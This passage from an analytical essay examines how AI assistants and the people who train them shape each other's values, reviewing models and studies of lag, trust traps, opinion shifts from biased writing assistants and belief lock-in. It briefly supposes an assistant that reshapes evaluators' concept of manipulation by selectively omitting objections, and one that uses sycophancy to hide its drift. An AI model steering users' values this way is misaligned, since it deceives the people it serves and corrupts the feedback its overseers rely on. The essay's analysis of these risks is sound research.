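The assistant's learning rate is λ, so if λ is 0.1, the assistant closes a tenth of the distance to the user at each step. The user moves toward the assistant's picture at rate α, and toward the environment at rate w by learning from experience. The user also moves at rate s toward N, the average position of the people they know. The random change represents trying things out.

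Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" because they expect an assistant that acts more consistently on its picture of the user to influence the user more. Since M is a running average of the user's earlier values, a higher α pulls the user's current values more strongly toward those earlier ones.

The environment either drifts in small steps or jumps suddenly. In the standard setting, a user at distance d from the environment has utility e^(−2d²), which is 1 at distance 0, 0.61 at 0.5 and 0.14 at 1. Users also delegate tasks to the assistant, which carries them out according to M, so an outdated M lowers their total utility too.

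### How far people fall behind

The effect of a slow assistant is easiest to see with one user, no social influence and an environment that moves at a steady speed v. Eventually all three move at that speed, with the user some way behind the environment and the assistant behind the user. The assistant moves λ times its distance from the user at each step. For that to equal v, the distance must be v/λ. The environment pulls the user forward by w times the user's lag, while the assistant pulls the user back by α times v/λ. The difference must also equal v:

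w × lag − αv/λ = v

lag = v(1 + α/λ)/w

Tomašev and colleagues reach the same result, written as (α + λ)v/(λw). With α at 0.1, cutting λ from 0.4 to 0.02 raises the lag from 1.25v/w to 6v/w. The table uses their standard values, 0.002 for drift and 0.05 for people's own learning, and assumes that the drift stays in one direction.

| Assistant's learning rate λ | User's lag | User's lag with standard values | Assistant's distance behind the user |
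|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | v/w | 0.04 | – |
| 0.4 | 1.25v/w | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 2v/w | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 6v/w | 0.24 | 0.10 |

At the standard learning rate of 0.1, the assistant doubles the lag but lowers total utility only slightly, to about 0.98, compared with 0.997 for a user without an assistant. The harm becomes serious when the assistant learns slowly, its pull is strong, or the environment changes quickly.

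Tomašev and colleagues also prove that, for one user and a steadily moving environment, total error always rises with α, so the best fixed amount of pull is the smallest possible. This is because the user in the model learns directly from the environment, while the assistant has only its memory of the user. Such an assistant has nothing to teach and can only hold its user back, so we can infer little from the theorem about an assistant that has found a useful distinction its users lack.

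The full simulations usually had 1,000 users, each with an assistant, and 60 scales of value. In one, Tomašev and colleagues suddenly shifted the environment by 0.8 and counted the steps until average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Stronger pull slowed recovery. In a related set of runs, recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, and faster-learning assistants removed much of the delay.

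In a shorter run of 150 steps, a shock of 1.5 came at step 30. Users with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α at 0.5 stayed far from the new environment. Tomašev and colleagues describe the second group as trapped, but they also prove that every gap closes eventually if the environment stops changing. In the one-person equations with the standard learning rates, a user free of the assistant's pull closes half the gap in about 14 steps, compared with about 25 steps when α is 0.1 and 80 when α is 0.5. At 0.5, more than a third of the gap would still remain when the run ended. Lock-in in this model is therefore a long delay, though it could last indefinitely if new shocks kept arriving.

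### The trust trap

Users in the model are more likely to rely on the assistant the more closely it matches them. In the standard setting, the chance of use is e^(−5g²), where g is the distance between V and M. This chance doesn't depend directly on the environment. If the user and assistant are both about 1 away from the environment but only 0.1 from each other, the user still relies on the assistant 95% of the time, although the user's utility is below 0.2. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

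The lag formula shows why users may not notice how far behind the environment they are. The distance between user and assistant is v/λ, which doesn't depend on α, so a stronger pull takes the user further from the environment without making the assistant seem any less like them. In the last row of the table, the user is six times as far behind as someone with no assistant, but the chance of use is still 95%. Sycophancy makes this worse by hiding part of the distance between user and assistant. If users perceive only half of g², the chance of use in that row rises to 97.5%.

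The charity could have the same problem. Its evaluators and its assistant might agree on which letters are acceptable while donors grew angry at all the letters. Both would be out of date, but their agreement would give the evaluators a reason to keep using the assistant.

Tomašev and colleagues extend the model to assistants that also control what people learn about the environment. Suppose half of what the evaluators know about donors comes from the assistant's summaries, which reflect M instead of E. With the standard rates, the evaluators' lag rises from 40v to 90v. An assistant that sorted complaints by its own idea of manipulation could have this effect, because complaints that didn't fit that idea might never reach the evaluators as complaints about manipulation.

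### An assistant that follows its own influence

Raising λ would help the assistant keep up with its evaluators, but the assistant would then follow them just as quickly when they picked up an idea from it as when they learned the idea from donors.

Fast updating has a drawback even when the assistant teaches people nothing. People's moral judgments vary from one occasion to the next, as measurements discussed later show. If these variations are independent, a running average keeps λ/(2 − λ) of their variance, which is 1% when λ is 0.02 and 25% when λ is 0.4. Tomašev and colleagues warn that fast adjustment may make the system oscillate.

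Another extension of their model is closer to an assistant that teaches. Developers give the assistant fixed values C, and at each step M moves toward both C and the user. Suppose the environment stays at 0, C is at 1, and the assistant moves toward C and the user at the same rate, 0.1. With the other rates at their standard values and no social influence, the user settles at 0.5 and the assistant at 0.75. If the assistant learns from the user four times as fast, the user settles at about 0.29. Faster learning helps here because the environment keeps correcting the user, and the assistant learns from those corrections.

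But people partly create the norms they live under, so a further extension has the environment move toward the population's average values. Tomašev and colleagues find that assistants can then slow change in a whole society's norms. If institutions follow people as fast as people learn from the environment, norms change at half the speed of the outside forces when α is 0, a third when α equals λ, and a seventh when α is five times λ.

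Combining the two extensions gives a more troubling result. If the environment follows the users, the assistants also move toward C, and no other outside force acts, the system can stop moving only when users, assistants and environment are all at C. Raising λ doesn't change this. At that point, people would agree with their assistants and do well under the prevailing norms, and everyone would hold the developers' values. For the charity, this would mean that the assistant's idea of manipulation had become standard in fundraising, so following it would protect the charity's reputation.

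Tomašev and colleagues assume that the environment indicates the right direction of change, but acknowledge that the assumption fails for harmful shifts such as the erosion of human rights. In such cases, a strong pull toward older values could protect people.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose an adaptive assistant, which weakens its pull when the user is far from the environment and restores it once the user has caught up. The assistant should also learn faster while its pull is weak. Otherwise its estimate of the user stays near the old position, and the assistant pulls the user back there when its pull returns. This works well in their simulation, but the method depends on knowing the distance between V and E, and so which values currently suit the user. They say that a real system would need substitutes for this knowledge. If the charity could measure which idea of manipulation was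 right, it could train the assistant on that measurement and would have much less need to follow its evaluators.

### Following only legitimate changes

Supporters of a changing target can reply that an AI should follow people only when their judgments changed in an acceptable way. In a series of posts, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann argues that alignment has to ensure that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, bases the same conclusion on three premises: values are malleable, some ways of changing them are legitimate and others aren't, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how values change.

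The second half of Ammann's condition separates her from people who would keep the AI from influencing anyone. Suppose an assistant noticed the pressure in some fundraising letters and hid it from Ruth so that her judgments stayed the same. The assistant could violate the condition even though it taught her nothing.

Her preliminary account of legitimacy relies on self-determination, the idea that people should direct changes in their own values. The evaluators came to call letter A manipulative because the charity and its donor chose the Friday deadline. That change looks self-determined if the assistant explained why it objects to such deadlines and the evaluators argued about it, with some accepting the wider meaning of "manipulative" and others rejecting it. It doesn't look self-determined if they read hundreds of the assistant's revisions and absorbed the wider meaning without noticing.

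The evaluators' comparisons can be the same in both versions, so a developer who wanted to follow only legitimate changes would need records of how people came to judge as they do. Ordinary preference data don't include these records.

Self-determination also gives doubtful answers in some cases. People absorb many of their concepts without deciding to, so a strict version of the condition would disqualify much of what they learned as children. A loose version would accept too much, because people can freely agree to an arrangement that turns them into someone they would now object to becoming. Ammann acknowledges that self-determination alone doesn't settle what is legitimate.

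### The conditions in Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran try to make such conditions precise in *Constructive Alignment* (February 2026). In their proposal, the AI estimates what would make a person's life go well and pursues it, but may use only policies that meet certain conditions on how they change the person. The table applies these conditions to the evaluators' wider idea of manipulation.

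| Condition | What it requires | The wider idea of "manipulative" |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little conflict between a person's wants, goals, identity and values | In doubt if evaluators now dislike letters the charity depends on |
| Reflective endorsement | Little regret when the person looks back at the end | Met if evaluators are glad they learned it |
| Bounded influence | Preferences that stay close to where a baseline would have left them | In doubt, because the shift is large |
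| Epistemic integrity | No expected increase in the factual errors behind preferences | Met, because evaluators are right about who chose the date |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Options kept open when the person's preferences are unclear | Favors keeping the older meaning available |

The epistemic integrity condition distinguishes Bob's case from Ruth's, because the AI gives Bob false beliefs while Ruth's marks are accurate. But Kanwal and Tran limit the condition to factual error and exclude moral disagreement, so it can't be used to decide whether choosing the deadline wrongs donors.

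Reflective endorsement is weaker protection than it sounds, because people look back with their final preferences. Evaluators who were taught new concepts would use those concepts to judge the teaching. Bob's conversion would pass the test if it lasted, for the same reason that Carroll and colleagues' final objective failed to protect him. Kanwal and Tran mention alternatives, such as requiring endorsement over a period instead of at one moment. These would detect changes that people soon regret, but not lasting ones.

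The inner coherence condition can count against good concepts. A woman who learned the term "sexual harassment" in 1975 might have found that her wish to keep her job now conflicted with her self-respect. The condition allows some conflict, but it would favor an assistant that left her comfortable over one that helped her see what was happening. Kanwal and Tran could answer that people should resolve such conflicts by revising their goals to fit their deeper values. But she may also have to find a new employer, and the conflict adds up for as long as it lasts.

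Bounded influence is the condition closest to an anchor. It limits how far people's average preferences under the AI's policy can differ from what they would have been under a baseline policy. The sum of the differences over all periods must stay within a budget B, and each period's difference must stay below a maximum.

If the charity measures the difference as the change in the share of evaluators who pick letter A, the drop from 73% to 27% is 46 points. A maximum of 10 rules out the lesson. Kanwal and Tran describe the maximum as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline in every period. Even evaluators who moved half a point a month would have to stop at 10 points.

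Adding up the shifts each month also makes the budget favor lessons that people forget. A permanent shift of 5 points adds 5 to the total every month, or 60 in a year, while a 9-point shift that evaluators drop after a month adds only 9. Because the formula compares averages, it could also miss a lesson that pushed half the evaluators one way and half the other. A developer could fix this by comparing whole distributions.

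Kanwal and Tran allow baselines other than an inactive AI, and suggest a human tutor as the baseline in education. A similar baseline would help Ruth. A good human editor might also have taught her to see the pressure in the letters, so the assistant could teach her this while using little of its budget. Whoever picks the baseline largely determines the result, though, since the charity could compare the assistant with a cautious editor or an aggressive fundraiser. Kanwal and Tran also concede that a baseline without intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect harms such as discrimination. In Wood's workplace, a small budget measured from such a baseline would have protected the judgments that needed to change.

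They don't specify the budgets, tolerances or measures of distance, and they present the conditions as one possible set. The framework therefore can't yet be used to judge the evaluators, but it shows which choices someone would have to defend.

### A budget for mutual adaptation

A budget of this kind has had one small test, in *Co-Alignment* (Li and Song, 2025), which proposes that people and AI systems adapt to each other within limits on both sides. Its training method penalizes both the AI and the human partner when their behavior moves too far from its starting point. It measures this movement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

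With two options, if the evaluators' chance of picking letter A falls from 73% to 60%, the divergence is about 0.04. If it falls to 27%, the divergence is about 0.46. A budget of 0.05 would let the assistant make the evaluators somewhat more wary of letter A, but would penalize it for reversing their preference.

Li and Song tested the method in a navigation game on a 64-square grid. The AI moves but sees only the nine squares around it, while its partner sees the whole map and sends short messages such as a direction or a number. The partner is a neural network standing in for a person, and it sometimes changes its messages in response to the AI or an automated instructor. The pair reached the goal in 85.5% of games when both adapted, compared with 70.3% when only the AI did.

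The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of human adaptation, because the version with a fixed partner also lacked the instructor and two other parts of the method. When Li and Song varied one setting at a time, the 15 variants succeeded in only about 3% to 16% of games. That is hard to reconcile with the 85.5% in the first set of results, and Li and Song don't explain the drop. Among these variants, loose budgets for how far the partner could change did better than tight ones, at 15.6% against 6.3%. If that pattern is real, limiting the partner's change made the pair less successful.

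Neither set of tests involved people, and games lasted at most 80 steps. Li and Song acknowledge both limits and say that how far an AI may influence human thinking needs wider discussion. The rules define success, as they do in chess, so the game can't test a change in what people count as manipulative.

### Who judges whether a change was legitimate

The evaluators may also have learned from an AI what counts as a legitimate change. The charity's case raises this problem because people use words like "manipulative" to decide whether they changed their minds in an acceptable way.

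Suppose the assistant had narrowed the word instead of widening it, so that evaluators now call something manipulative only if it contains a false statement, and had taught them this by leaving out every objection to the narrower meaning. The evaluators might have called this manipulation by their old standard, which covered any kind of deception. But everything the assistant told them was true, so under the new standard they could reflect honestly on how they were taught and still approve.

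The charity could judge a lesson by the standard the evaluators held before it. The assistant then couldn't change the standard it was judged by, but any flaws in that standard would remain. Many people in 1970 might have said that Wood and the other women were teaching one another to take offense, and by the standards of the time that could have counted as a bad influence. If the charity used the evaluators' later standard instead, a lesson could pass just because it had changed that standard. If it required lessons to meet both standards, Wood's concept could still fail the earlier one.

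An auditor could check some facts about the lesson without relying on the disputed word. These include whether evaluators knew that the idea came from the assistant, whether they heard the best case against it, whether those who rejected it kept their jobs, and whether people gave it up when the reasons for it turned out to be false. The charity could list these checks before introducing the assistant, so that the procedure stays the same even if the evaluators' conclusions change.

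Choosing the list is also a value judgment, and an earlier assistant may have influenced it, for example by persuading people that disclosing the source is enough. But the list would be harder to corrupt than a single word, because an assistant would have to change people's minds about several separate requirements. Using the list also requires people who can judge the case against the concept without having learned from the assistant. Employers and judges outside Wood's group had to be persuaded to accept her concept, and some of them had reasons to resist it. An assistant that most people use could spread a concept before anyone outside its influence had a chance to object.

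## Whether a new concept changes people's values or only their descriptions

Evaluators who judge differently after adopting an AI's concept may have the same values as before and only be describing the cases more accurately. If so, their later judgments are better evidence of values they already had, and developers have good reason to train on them. People who want us to learn machine concepts hope for this. But if the concept changed what the evaluators value, an AI trained on their later judgments will learn values it taught them. Supporters of uninfluenced judgment would then align the AI with the earlier values, while supporters of a changing target would ask whether the change was legitimate.

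### One reversal, several explanations

Suppose an evaluator at the charity judges letters by how well they move readers to act, and the assistant has recently taught her to notice a second feature, how much time they leave donors to decide. Letter A scores 3 on the first feature and 0 on the second, and letter B scores 2 on both. Before she could see the second feature, she preferred A, by 3 to 2. Now she weighs both equally and prefers B, by 4 to 3. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, her chance of picking A falls from 73% to 27%.

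At least three stories fit this reversal:

| Explanation | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Doesn't notice the feature, but would give it a weight of 1 | Notices it and gives it a weight of 1 |
| Value change | Notices the feature and gives it a weight of 0 | Notices it and gives it a weight of 1 |
| Both at once | Doesn't notice the feature and would give it a weight of 0 | Notices it and gives it a weight of 1 |

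Her score for a letter can be written as:

score = familiar feature + n × w × new feature

Here n is 1 if she notices the new feature and 0 if she doesn't, and w is the weight she gives it. Her choices depend only on the product n × w, which goes from 0 to 1 in every row of the table. More comparisons of the same kind would measure the product more precisely without separating n from w. Kanwal and Tran similarly argue that expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets their approval by shaping what they want.

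In the discovery story, someone can care about a feature she has never noticed. This means that she would take it into account as soon as she saw it, because of something she already valued, such as not rushing people into decisions. The weight she gives the feature is new in one sense, but it follows from an older value. Whether her values changed can therefore depend on how general a value we mean.

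### What would separate the explanations

The charity could teach her to see the feature before the assistant gives any opinion of it, for example by having her sort letters by who chose the deadline, with no hint that one kind is worse. If she sorts them correctly and still prefers A, she gives the feature a weight below 0.5, because B wins only when 2 + 2w is more than 3. If she then switches to B after hearing the assistant criticize such deadlines, her values seem to have changed. If she switches as soon as she can sort the letters, discovery is more likely.

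Further comparisons could measure the weight. If the weight is 1, she should be indifferent between letter B and a letter that scores 4 on the familiar feature and 0 on the new one. The test should take place without the assistant, because people may defer to an answer on the screen. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judging groups of faces changed their answer on about a third of the trials in which an AI disagreed with them.

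A stronger test would vary the assistant's attitude. The charity could randomly divide its evaluators into two groups and teach both to recognize deadlines chosen by the sender. One group's assistant would criticize these deadlines, while the other's would treat them as ordinary. If both groups ended up with a weight of about 1, the evaluators probably already had that weight before the lesson. If the first group ended up at 1.5 and the second at 0.2, the evaluators would have taken much of the weight from the assistant. The first group would then prefer B by 5 to 3, and the second would prefer A by 3 to 2.4.

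Records from before the lesson could also help. An evaluator who had already complained about phone calls that hurry donors probably cared about giving donors time. None of this evidence is perfect, because even a neutral sorting exercise draws attention to a feature and may lead people to treat it as important. Some people may also have had no settled view, before the lesson, of how much the feature mattered. The tests would work better for a descriptive concept such as "the sender chose the date" than for "manipulative", which is hard to teach without implying disapproval.

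### Mistaking a missing concept for a preference

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2024) shows how an observer who ignores people's concepts can mistake their values. The paper uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. For example, Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a family bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by going through a building. The building is unlocked, but she doesn't realize this, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

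The researchers tested this with simulated walkers in three mazes. Each maze had a pink goal and a yellow goal, and some of the blocks in the way had gaps that a walker could pass through. Some walkers knew about the gaps, while others treated every block as solid. One program inferred only which goal the walker preferred, and a second also inferred whether the walker knew about the gaps.

In the hard case, the walker preferred the pink goal but didn't understand the gaps, and so reached it in only one of the three mazes. The first program confidently inferred that the walker preferred yellow, while the second correctly inferred pink. Of 100 people shown the same routes, 70% got the hard case right and at least 98% got each of the others right. People's inferences correlated more closely with the second program's (0.97) than with the first's (0.76), but each correlation is based on only four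 scenarios.

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much an observer can lose by ignoring the walker's concepts:

loss ≤ γ × R × D / (1 − γ)²

R is the size of the largest possible reward for one step. D measures how far the walker's expectations about an action's results differ from what happens, and ranges from 0 to 2. The discount rate γ, which is below 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, the limit is 90 times R × D, and with γ at 0.99 it is 9,900 times R × D. Actual losses can be much smaller, but the formula shows why a conceptual mismatch can cause large losses in tasks with distant consequences.

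If Alice learned that the building was unlocked and went to the bakery the next day, a change in her concepts would have reversed her behavior without changing her values. This is clear only because the researchers fixed the walkers' rewards in advance. If someone showed Alice the door and also talked her into liking bakeries, a program that assumed her tastes were fixed would attribute the whole change in her behavior to the door. The researchers also knew which feature a walker might miss, and they acknowledge that real situations contain countless more features.

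### Adopting a word without noticing

People can also pick up an AI's words while their concepts and values stay the same. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, examined 737,083 hours of unscripted podcast conversation. They estimated how often speakers would have used a word without ChatGPT by combining usage data for other words that had followed a similar trend before its release. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release, but later fell to 15% below it. The researchers suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it was known as a sign of AI writing. Other words, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common than estimated.

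Yakura and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each pair of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", the researchers randomly chose which one the chatbot would use. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other 23% of the time.

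The random assignment makes this good evidence that the chatbot caused the change, but switching from "cup" to "mug" changes only the word. Yakura and colleagues ask whether more consequential ways of thinking could spread in the same way. Neither the podcasts nor the game could test this.

Only 15 of the 496 participants noticed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary. If people can absorb a word without noticing, they may absorb a concept that way too, so a developer shouldn't rely on evaluators to say which of their concepts came from an AI.

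### Criteria that change during grading

The clearest observations of changing concepts come from people who grade AI output. For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues built a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's answers. GPT-4 suggests criteria, the user marks some answers as good or bad, and the tool selects checks that agree with those marks. They watched nine professionals use it, most of them on a task where a model listed the entities named in 100 tweets.

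The participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but grading also changed their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad answers, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria to better fit the model's behavior. Two participants at first rejected any answer that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant, unsure how to treat hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

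Someone who adds a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake has probably made a discovery, since they likely disliked such mistakes all along. Relaxing a criterion is harder to interpret. The two participants may have realized that their strict rule was a poor description of what they wanted, or they may have lowered their standard because the model kept failing to meet it. In both cases the concept of a good answer changed, but nobody measured what the participants valued.

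This study was small and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people's criteria would drift as much when they grade human-written answers. But if people find out what they want partly by looking at outputs, criteria they write beforehand will leave out some things they care about, which is a problem for supporters of uninfluenced judgment. One participant twice marked an answer as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. Grades given for this reason are a more stable target for the developer, but they reflect the evaluator's current opinion less accurately.

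### Opinions after writing with an AI

The causal evidence that AI systems change opinions is stronger. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without help. Two other groups saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Participants could accept the suggestions word by word or ignore them.

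People who wrote posts about social media with an opinionated assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for its side. Convenience explains some of this, because people who finished quickly followed the assistant more. But those who spent four to six minutes writing also moved toward its view. In a later survey, 45% of those whose assistant favored social media called it good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. An assistant critical of social media moved opinions the other way by a similar amount, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

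The assistant's slant was hard to notice. Even among participants who disagreed with it, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced. Participants' posts leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence. Jakesch and colleagues would have expected a gradual shift if one argument after another had persuaded people. They think the assistant may have given people new things to consider, but that people may also have inferred their opinions from what they found themselves writing.

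In March 2026, a team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman published a larger follow-up in *Science Advances*. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants, whose attitudes also moved toward the assistant's position. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions shifted attitudes more than prewritten arguments did, and that warning people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't prevent the shift.

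If the participants had only been learning facts or arguments, reading them should have changed their opinions about as much as writing with suggestions did. The difference makes that explanation less likely, although people may also think harder about an argument when they write it themselves. Both teams measured opinions, which combine values with beliefs. Someone may become more positive about social media after remembering that it keeps distant relatives in touch, while caring about family as much as before.

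An AI can also change opinions by directing people's attention. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results. An AI-generated summary moved their attitudes and their support for policies toward the view it expressed. Placing the summary at the top of the page rather than in the middle increased its effect on attitudes but not on policy support.

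*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, found that participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. To see why this matters, suppose the letters in the two-feature example also differ on a third feature, such as how honestly they describe what a donation will achieve. A scores 2 on this feature and B scores 0. The evaluator would give it a weight of 1 if they noticed it, but they haven't, and the assistant never mentions it.

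| Features the evaluator sees | Letter A | Letter B | Preferred letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The familiar one | 3 | 2 | A |
| The familiar one and the one the assistant taught | 3 | 4 | B |
| All three | 5 | 4 | A |

Suppose a person correctly prefers option A to option B by her own values, then switches to B after an AI teaches her about some of the features she cares about. Her new preference is wrong by those same values, even though everything she learned was true. Learning true things about the options therefore isn't enough to make people's later judgments better evidence. It also matters whether the AI taught them a fair selection of the features they care about.

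People's writing is less reliable evidence than their survey answers. In the five studies of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 2,939 people wrote about politics with and without an AI's help, and 11,091 readers judged the texts. The AI's help distorted readers' impressions of the writers and their opinions. If the charity's evaluators used the assistant to help explain their choices, a developer might misread their views even if the assistant hadn't changed them.

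Choices that require a sacrifice may be better evidence of values than surveys or essays. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes an experiment at Washington University with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player offers to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Participants who thought their decisions would help train an AI rejected more unfair offers, even when this cost them money, and kept doing so later without the AI. Their behavior changed, and perhaps also how much money they would give up for fairness. But the researchers attribute the later rejections to habit, and participants said they wanted to teach the AI what is fair, which suggests that they already valued fairness. Believing that they were training the AI was enough to change their choices, even though it didn't teach them a new concept.

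### How much judgments change anyway

Before attributing a reversal to an AI, a developer needs to know how often people reverse themselves without one. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed on eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The main analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons and included the same six test cases twice.

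On average, participants gave a different answer to the same kidney case about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the case had more trade-offs. If a participant's choices in such a case were independent and favored A 73% of the time, any two choices would differ about 39% of the time, so the participants' actual judgments were fairly stable by comparison.

The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. A person's models agreed less when more time had passed between sessions, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some people came to rely more on the feature they considered most important. Others, whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, kept using many features but changed the weights considerably. AI models trained on a person's past choices had an error rate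 16 percentage points higher for this second group than for the most stable participants.

This study comes closest to measuring values, because a weight on waiting time or dependent children is at least partly a moral priority. But 60 choices give only a rough estimate of eight weights, so some of the apparent change could be error in the fitted models. Even real changes in the weights have several explanations. Keswani and colleagues point out that someone who starts to use fewer features may be tired, or may have worked out what matters most to them. They say the data don't show why people changed, call this a fundamental limitation of learning from choices, and recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

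Random reversals among many evaluators couldn't explain a fall from 73% to 27% in the share who pick letter A, but a shared drift might. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied about 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed language models. They included only models that had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. It also rose among votes from the same network address, which the researchers used to follow individual voters. But in 2024, when most of the voting took place, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

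Chen and colleagues note that voters could have raised their threshold for an acceptable answer or started to notice more flaws. Their data can't separate the two, for much the same reason that choices can't separate n from w. Suppose the evaluator sees only the familiar feature, so A scores 3 and B scores 2, and she accepts any letter that scores at least 2.5. She will reject both letters if she raises her threshold to 3.5, or if she keeps the old threshold but reads more closely and takes a point off each. Either way, she still prefers A to B. The votes therefore show a stricter standard, but there is little evidence in them that people changed what they value in an answer.

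Asking people about each feature separately can help answer this question. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. Each person rated the same human-written idea in both rounds, without being told they would see it again. They scored every idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score. Zhang, Wang and Chen then estimated how much each quality contributed to the overall score.

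Individual ratings of the repeated idea changed considerably between rounds, with a reliability of about 0.59 (1 would be perfect agreement). The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance. But the weights on the eight qualities stayed stable. In this case, people's perceptions of the idea seem to have varied more than their priorities, although 63 people may be too few to detect small changes in the weights.

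Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI system to the first round of ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. The apparent improvement in scores disappeared once they corrected for how people's ratings of the repeated idea had changed. A developer who compared only the raw scores would have mistaken a change in the raters for an improvement in the system.

The charity could use the same method to check whether its evaluators' weights had changed, but only for features they could already recognize. If an evaluator couldn't tell which letters hurry donors, her ratings from before the lesson wouldn't show how much she would have cared about that feature. The charity would have to teach her to recognize such letters first, then measure the weight before the assistant told her what to think of them.

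## Whether feedback between people and AI entrenches a model's biases

If an AI changes one evaluator's judgment, later experience may change it back. But the change is harder to correct once the AI has learned the new judgment from the evaluator and passed it on to many other people, who then seem to confirm it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that language models and their users reinforce each other's beliefs in this way until a whole population settles on a false one. They call this lock-in and support the idea with a theorem, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations.

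### Counting the same evidence twice

The theorem is about people estimating an unknown quantity. Suppose 100 evaluators at the charity want to know what share of donors later regret a gift made to meet a Friday deadline. Each week, every evaluator updates her estimate by phoning some donors and asking the assistant, which has learned from everyone's estimates. She treats the assistant's answer as separate evidence, but part of it comes from her own calls, so she counts those calls twice. The assistant then learns from her more confident estimate, and its answers lead her colleagues to count the same calls again.

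In the model, a belief consists of an estimate and a confidence, which rises by one unit with each measurement. People combine two beliefs by adding the confidences and averaging the estimates, with more weight on the more confident one. This method is correct if the beliefs rest on separate evidence. A listener multiplies the other party's confidence by a number called trust before adding it. At a trust of 1 the listener counts all of that confidence, and at 0.1 a tenth of it. The AI's trust in people represents how strongly it learns from their judgments.

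With N − 1 people and one AI, a lap around the loop, from people to the AI and back, multiplies confidence by:

(N − 1) × the AI's trust in people × people's trust in the AI

Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs settle on the true value with probability 1 if this number is 1 or less, and with probability 0 if it is above 1. An extension covers trust that differs between people and changes slowly.

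With 100 evaluators and one assistant, N is 101. If trust is 0.1 each way, the assistant takes on a tenth of each evaluator's confidence, which adds up to the confidence of ten evaluators. Each evaluator then takes on a tenth of that total, which equals the confidence of one evaluator. Confidence returns undiminished, so the loop is exactly at the threshold. At the threshold, beliefs still settle on the truth, though people become overconfident. Any higher trust leads to lock-in.

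The table tracks how much weight one evaluator's first-week calls carry in a colleague's belief. The correct weight is 1, because the calls are one real measurement.

| Trust each way | Confidence multiplied per lap by | Weight after 1 lap | After 16 laps | After 40 laps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 0.012 | 1.16 | 118 |

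At a trust of 0.11, the colleague eventually treats one week of calls as if it were 118. The oldest calls gain the most weight because they have been around the loop most often. Calls from the first ten laps keep about 85% of the total weight, however many calls the evaluators make afterward. In the two-share calculation, a steady outside pull always prevailed eventually. Here, the evaluators get new evidence every week, but it has little effect because the loop inflates their confidence faster than the evidence comes in.

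### How large the error is, and whose

The theorem rules out an exactly correct belief, but the error could be tiny. Suppose trust is 0.11 each way, and the assistant and all the evaluators make equally good measurements with independent errors. The permanent error is then typically about 3% of a single measurement's error, because the errors of 100 people mostly cancel out.

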